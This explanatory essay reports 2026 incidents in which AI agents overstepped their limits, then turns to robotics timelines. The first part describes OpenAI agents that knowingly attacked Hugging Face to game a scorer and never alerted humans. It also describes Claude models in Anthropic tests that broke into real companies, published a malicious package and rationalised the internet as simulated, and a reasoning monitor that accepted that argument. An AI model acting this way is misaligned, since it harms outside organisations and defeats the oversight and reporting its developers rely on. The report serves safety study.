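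Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and that interest was the main motive for about 60. About 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. An AI model produced these counts, and the investigators did not have time to check them closely. The two motives also overlap, because another agent's record could contain both a solution and clues about the scorer.

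The agents broke into a company to fool a scorer that didn't exist. OpenAI's scoring didn't involve reading transcripts, so they could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

The agents understood that the attack was outside their task. One noted this in its reasoning, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at that stage took part. Only three to six agents in all the transcripts considered alerting a human, and none did.

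Their ethical judgement was also strangely uneven. One agent wanted to send the owner of a private dataset a polite email to ask for access, and consulted the others first. Another agent vetoed the email because contacting a real person might amount to manipulation. The agent that vetoed it had found the Hugging Face passwords the group was using and discovered one of the ways in.

The agents also made many ordinary mistakes. One announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Another accidentally impersonated a fellow agent. Several confidently predicted when their computers would restart, and were wrong. But they corrected many of these mistakes together. When one agent's experiment permanently ended its own run, others warned everyone not to repeat it, and after the impersonation some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. Agents that were about to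 run out of time volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, so that others could learn from the results. The calculation for independent copies doesn't account for how one copy's failure improves the others' chances when they share what they learn.

The agents never found what they were looking for at Hugging Face. Many of them, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside the group shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. The agents' misunderstanding of the scorer made the attack pointless but did not protect Hugging Face.

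People had also had a chance to stop it. On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents caused a failure in one of OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI investigated, installed a clean copy and restarted its experiments on 7 July. By the following evening, agents were exchanging messages again. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warnings. The calculation about exposure assumed that a noticed mistake ends the plan, but here the agents' mistakes exposed them and people did not respond strongly enough.

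This investigation is limited because Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read the transcripts. Their conclusion that agents knew they were out of bounds is based on checks of only 10 to 30 transcripts. But those transcripts contain explicit statements of this, which a counting error could not account for.

### A simulated internet that was real

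OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models' task was to find a flag in a fictional company's network. Anthropic told them they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up left the connection open. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

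Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (making a model act as its developer intends). In September, after finding a fourth incident and studying the first three in more detail, Anthropic revised this view and also blamed the models' recklessness and biased reasoning. The biased reasoning led them to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet. The models behaved quite differently from one another.

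Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In four separate runs it attacked the real company, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of customer or business data. It recognised the company was real but assumed the exercise included it. When Anthropic replayed parts of these runs with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

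Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. One of them leaked a password, and the model used it to enter a security company's database. The model had initially reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026.

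An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It had tested whether the internet was real and concluded that it was using a complete replica. It stopped when it realised that its target had nothing to do with the exercise. That may have been luck, because the model carried on attacking in most of Anthropic's replays from around that point.

Anthropic's experiments with Mythos 5 help distinguish a mistaken belief from a convenient one. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from a run on its own, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said so about only 1%. Earlier steps in the run evidently affected how it interpreted later ones.

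The researchers then returned to the point just before the model committed to its plan and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted against outside systems stayed at around 45%. If the model had simply been mistaken, correcting the mistake should have changed its behaviour. Only a blunt statement that the target was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package there, and in 22% of those replays it still looked for a simulated place to publish it.

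Reminders about the limits of the task worked only briefly. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% after it had taken three more turns. This is a reason not to rely too much on LeCun's safeguards if they are written rules, because a rule that a model follows at the start of a task may have much less effect hours later.

### Misreading, disregard and weak containment

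These incidents had several causes, and their relative importance varied:

| | Misread its situation | Ignored limits it understood | Weak containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face agents | Yes, about the scorer | Yes, in most cases | Yes, though the agents broke through it |
| Opus 4.7 | Yes, about permission | Not clearly | Yes |
| Mythos 5 | Yes, against strong evidence | Probably, in part | Yes |
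| Internal research model | Yes, until near the end | Not clearly | Yes |

Disregard for the rules best explains the Hugging Face attack. The agents' mistake about the scorer gave them a reason to attack, but they knew that the attack was outside their task and went ahead anyway. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models acted against the goals of their assigned tasks. Russell and Bensinger described this pattern, although the agents were pursuing a test score and showed no sign of wanting power for its own sake.

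The Opus 4.7 case comes closest to a plain failure of common sense. Nobody had told the model where it could search, but a human tester who found a real company with the right name would surely ask before attacking it. The model's response to clues about authorisation suggests that better information would have prevented much of the harm. The internal model behaved similarly, but made some effort to check.

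Mythos 5 doesn't fit neatly under either heading. Its belief that it was in a simulation was partly a misreading, but the evidence that should have changed its mind hardly affected what it did. The faulty set-up can't fully explain its behaviour, because it also misbehaved in AISI's tests, where, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it had internet access by design.

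Better containment would have prevented all of Anthropic's incidents, since the models could not have attacked outside systems without a connection. It is a less complete solution for OpenAI, whose agents found their own way out of containment. Containment is also less practical for agents that companies sell, because most customers want an agent that can use the internet.

None of this shows how often such things happen. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but many of the other runs may never have reached the internet, so the rate among runs that did could be much higher. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, but that count doesn't give a rate either. Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely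 in ordinary use. Its models had been told to attack something and were running without their usual safeguards.

### Great skill and poor judgement

A foolish mistake does more damage when a more capable system makes it. An early chatbot that wrongly believed the internet was simulated could only have written something silly. Mythos 5 had the same kind of false belief, but it also had enough skill to break into a security company's database.

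Fewer mistakes therefore don't guarantee less harm. Suppose that a new model makes half as many serious errors per task as the old one, that people give it three times as many tasks, and that each error does ten times as much damage because the model has wider access. The expected harm changes by a factor of:

0.5 × 3 × 10 = 15

The numbers are invented, but companies tend to give more work and more access to models that perform better. The reassuring argument is therefore backwards for accidents. Mistakes make a long secret plan less likely to succeed, but an agent without any plan can still do serious damage by accident while failing at its task.

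Better judgement should reduce such accidents, and newer models show some signs of improvement. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took the harmful action only after stating that the environment was simulated. This time they were right, so the test can't show what they would do on the real internet.

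A system that understands its limits and ignores them would still be dangerous if it had better judgement. If the ExploitGym agents had understood how OpenAI scored the test, they would have had no reason to attack Hugging Face. They could have submitted the flags they had already worked out, and OpenAI might have mistaken the results for real skill. They would have done less harm that week, but their cheating would have been harder to notice.

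Clumsy failures are useful as warnings. Writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last. That is a personal opinion, and later incidents may well prove it wrong. But as agents make fewer obvious mistakes, developers will have to rely more on deliberate monitoring, which can repeat a model's errors. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning, and it missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument that the internet was simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, however, which can block an action before it takes effect, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

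## How long could the gap in physical skill last?

AI's dependence on human labour gives people some protection, but only until robots can do the work. The European Union took more than three years to turn its AI Act from a proposal into law, so if robots match human physical skill in two years, governments will probably have few new rules in place. If it takes thirty years, governments could pass several such laws, see how each one worked and correct the mistakes. Forecasters disagree by decades about how long the gap will last, largely because they disagree about how much AI can speed up research and physical industry.

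### Robots that build robots

AI that does research could shorten the gap. By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Programming is only part of research, but if AI learned to do the rest, many thousands of copies could work on the learning methods and designs that robots still lack.

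Someone would then have to build the robots. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The industrial explosion*, expect people to do it at first, and they describe three stages:

- AI directs human workers, for example by telling a novice through an earpiece which bolt to tighten. Physical output could rise tenfold within a few years.
- Robots replace the workers. Robot factories build more robot factories, and their number doubles about once a year with existing physical technology.
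- Microscopic machines build products, including copies of themselves, in days or weeks.

One critic, David Manheim, thought the first estimate might be far too low. It assumes that workers' ability follows a normal distribution, but if the best workers are many times better than average, AI could raise output much more by bringing everyone up to their level. Such large differences are more plausible among engineers than among manual workers. According to Erdil's variance argument, people differ least in everyday physical skills, so matching the best workers would raise output less there.

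The third stage relies partly on a comparison with how fast living things multiply. A reader objected that evolution may not have found the fastest possible rate, just as a cheetah's speed does not limit a robot's. Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times of a week, and the limits natural resources might set, in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* Bacteria multiply quickly on food already around them, while a robot factory needs refined metals and computer chips, so the comparison with biology may suggest a rate that is too low or too high.

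The one-year figure for the second stage has independent support. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) used US government data on what 402 industries buy from each other, along with data on the equipment each one holds. He calculated how fast these industries could expand together if robots did the work and all output went into further expansion. Output would double roughly every year, or in "well under two years" allowing for construction time. If people consumed half of the output, it would double every 20 months. Binder argues that growth is slower today because a country can build more factories but can't manufacture workers for them.

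He also calculated how soon a $30,000 robot would pay for itself by replacing a worker who costs $30 an hour:

$30,000 ÷ $30 = 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of non-stop work

Real robots are slow and have to stop for repairs. But even a robot that worked 12 hours a day at a quarter of human speed would earn back its price in 333 days, not counting electricity and maintenance. Once robots work reliably, their price is therefore unlikely to delay their spread for long.

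All of this assumes that AI can control robots. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. This is nearly true by definition, because steering a robot by remote control is a remote job. But it also means that an AI able to do every remote job, which is his starting point, is harder to build. An AI could be excellent at research and still be unable to put a pen in its holder, which roughly describes the best models in 2026. Such an AI could direct human workers, but robot factories would have to wait until AI could control the robots.

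### Gearboxes, mines and worn-out fingers

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, asked how quickly manufacturers could respond if humanoids suddenly became able to do most manual work. They estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West, although converting a car plant can be quicker.

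The scarcest parts are reducers, gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong movement of a joint. A fairly simple humanoid needs six of one type, and the world makes about 3 million of these a year:

3 million ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

That would take the entire supply, including the reducers that other machines now use. But suppliers can expand. Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 would be clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million would be plausible. Ten million would be one for every 350 workers in the world. They assumed that human managers would run the expansion and didn't account for robots building robots, so their figures may be too low for Davidson and Hadshar's scenario.

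Robots that build more robots also have to replace those that wear out. Suppose a fleet can build as many robots in a year as it contains. If 10% wear out each year, the fleet grows by 90% and doubles in 1.1 years. If half wear out, it doubles in 1.7 years, and if all of them do, it never grows. Nobody yet has years of data on how long general-purpose robots last under heavy use.

Durability is also slow to research. If it takes 3,000 successful attempts to show that a robot folds shirts reliably, and each takes five minutes, 100 robots can complete them in two and a half hours. But running 100 robots for a week won't show whether a fingertip sensor will last two years, although harsher conditions can speed up the test somewhat. A very clever AI could choose better experiments and simulate some of them, but it would still have to wait for others.

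Raw materials may add to the delay, because a new mine often takes more than ten years to open. The cost of mining should matter less. Binder points out that mining is only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would barely slow growth. Electricity generation would also be slow to expand. In Binder's simulation, it takes about four years to double, then another two to double again.

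Small differences in doubling time matter a great deal because growth compounds. Growing from a million robots to a billion takes ten doublings:

| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Time to grow from a million to a billion |
|---|---|---|
| One week | Discussed by Forethought | 10 weeks |
| One year | Davidson and Hadshar's second stage, and Binder | 10 years |
| 20 months | Binder, if people consume half of output | 17 years |
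| Three years | Average for today's robots of all types | 30 years |
| Eight years | Today's industrial robot arms | About 80 years |

Even if the number of robots doubled every year, people would still do much of the world's physical work for several years. Doubling every week would change that, but it depends on technology that doesn't exist.

### Why Erdil expected decades

Erdil doubted that AI research would speed up enough to start this process. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (April 2025), he gave a median of about 20 years until AI could do all remote work, with a 30% chance that it would take ten years or less. He argued that AI research needs real-world data and computing power for experiments, so adding millions of automated researchers would soon stop helping. He gave about a 10% chance that software progress would speed up tenfold in the next decade without much more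 hardware, but admitted that his arguments against it were "not very strong".

His 20-year estimate was based partly on revenue. He estimated that people earn about $20 trillion a year worldwide for work they could do remotely. If the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach that level in seven or eight years, but such rapid growth usually slows. The weakness of this method is that AI might do the work for much less than people earn, so automation could be complete long before revenue reached $20 trillion.

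Erdil also used Moravec's paradox. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but he estimated that they were only about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at tasks such as online research. He expected this advantage to keep shrinking as AI took on work that brains do well, so that automating all remote work would take at least as much computation as the brains now doing it. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together performed about 4 × 10^21 operations a second. With 10^15 for one brain:

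4 × 10^21 ÷ 10^15 = 4 million brains

Erdil has since shortened his timeline. In 2025, the Dwarkesh Podcast described him and Tamay Besiroglu, his co-founder at the automation company Mechanize, as having "2045+ timelines". In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reported that Erdil's median for full automation was 2040 in November 2026. Erdil also gave around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. The change in Erdil's timeline may be larger than five years if the new date includes physical jobs, which the 2025 essay left out.

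Other forecasters have also revised their dates, in both directions. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracked well-known forecasters and found that several moved their dates later during 2025. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 then moved them earlier. These swings suggest that the dates depend heavily on the latest models. Almost all of the forecasts concern work at a computer.

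### From a self-steering minivan to Waymo

Driverless cars show how long a physical skill can take to go from demonstration to ordinary use. In 1995 two Carnegie Mellon researchers crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for about 98% of the way while they worked the pedals. Ten years later, five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile desert race. In 2015 a blind man rode alone on public roads in a car from Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo. In 2020 Waymo opened a driverless ride service to the general public in Phoenix.

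Most of the delay over those 25 years was technical. Arizona's government had welcomed driverless testing since 2015, and Google's parent company could easily afford it, but the public service in Phoenix still took five more years to launch. The last 2% of steering was much harder than the first 98%, because a car has to cope with rare events such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light.

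Since 2020, regulation and cost have mattered more. Waymo provided 15 million rides in 2025 and operated in 15 US cities by October 2026 (Hong 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). To pay for this growth, it raised $16 billion from investors in February and borrowed another $5 billion in October. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and other businesses lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter.

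*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports, from the state regulator's data, that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California in September. Waymo reported on five counties until the regulator approved a larger area in August, and now reports on 18. But in the third quarter its cars drove 47.9% of their miles without a passenger, which adds to the cost of each ride.

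Some technical problems also remain. Waymo's remote staff helped its cars 161,824 times in California that quarter, or about once every 200 miles. That rate hadn't improved since the previous quarter, so human work still grows with the fleet. However, Waymo can now expand quickly. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes how it expanded five service areas within one week.

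If household robots follow the same timeline as driverless cars, their arrival date depends on which stage they have reached. If tidying an unfamiliar bedroom in 2025 was like the minivan trip of 1995, a dependable public service would arrive around 2050. If it was more like the ride of 2015, the date would be around 2030. Robots may also progress at a different pace from cars. A dropped shirt is much less serious than a crash, so companies can sell household robots before they are as reliable as a driverless car. But progress could be slower because household robots have to handle objects, whereas a car mostly has to avoid touching them. AI may also speed up robotics research, which it couldn't do for most of Waymo's history.

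### Slow adoption and false comfort

Narayanan draws a different lesson from Waymo. In *AI as Normal Technology*, he argues that people don't need to predict breakthroughs because new technology spreads slowly enough for them to react. Factories took 40 years to replace steam power with electricity. Waymo started testing on public roads more than 15 years ago. Governments had plenty of time to plan help for drivers who would lose work, but they mostly didn't, and some people now want to ban the cars instead.

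Narayanan also warns against assuming that robots will stay clumsy, and calls it "false comfort" to conclude that nobody needs to worry about them yet. Robotics could have a sudden breakthrough, as image recognition did. Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’* reports that the economist Daron Acemoglu expects manufacturing and construction jobs to take longer to automate because of the limitations of robotics. That is a reasonable reading of the current evidence, but it doesn't rule out a breakthrough.

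These two views are compatible, since a skill can appear suddenly in a laboratory and still take years to spread. Binder replies that slow adoption would only delay an industrial explosion, and calls a few years "a rounding error" compared with the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. But a few years are still valuable for planning. Narayanan's argument is weaker if AI speeds up the spread of robots, and he allows for this. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he says his framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself.

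Slow adoption also protects jobs better than it protects against takeover. Even if robots were rare in homes and on building sites, there could be enough of them to run a few power stations and chip factories. A government or company that wanted to replace its workers in those plants wouldn't have to wait for everyone else to buy robots.

### Which signs would show the gap closing?

Few forecasters give a date for robots that can do most physical work. Erdil expects AI to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027, which is a much narrower skill. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, and on his view capable robots could follow soon after. Brooks's rule is that a robot technology needs at least ten years after a laboratory demonstration. Counting from the tidying tests of 2025, dependable household robots would then arrive in about 2035 at the earliest.

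The time needed to manufacture robots sets a rough lower limit on how long the gap could last. If robots gained most manual skills by the end of 2028, and manufacturers then expanded as quickly as Denain and Rivière think plausible, factories would be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2031. If robots gained those skills in 2040, Erdil's median estimate, they might not be that common until well into the 2040s. A gap of only two years therefore looks unlikely, but it would be unsafe to assume that the gap will last thirty.

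Several changes would show that the shorter estimates are closer to the truth:

- Robots succeed at most jobs they haven't practised, in buildings they haven't seen. No system came close to this in the RoboColosseum tests of autumn 2026.
- Each remote worker looks after many more robots. Waymo's rate of one intervention per 200 miles is a simple example of a figure to watch.
- Companies buy second and third batches of humanoids for ordinary work. Denain and Rivière say that most buyers in 2026 want them for research or marketing.
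- Reducer makers and robot companies start building many new factories. This would give at least several months' warning before production rises.

The ability of AI to run essential industries without people would be a later sign, and it would matter more for catastrophic risk. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, points out that if people stopped work in any major industry today, its output would fall to zero. She uses "adequacy" to mean that machines could keep producing something, however slowly, without any people. If AI reached adequacy in electricity, mining, chipmaking and robot repair together, it could keep itself running without human workers even while robots were still slower and clumsier than people.
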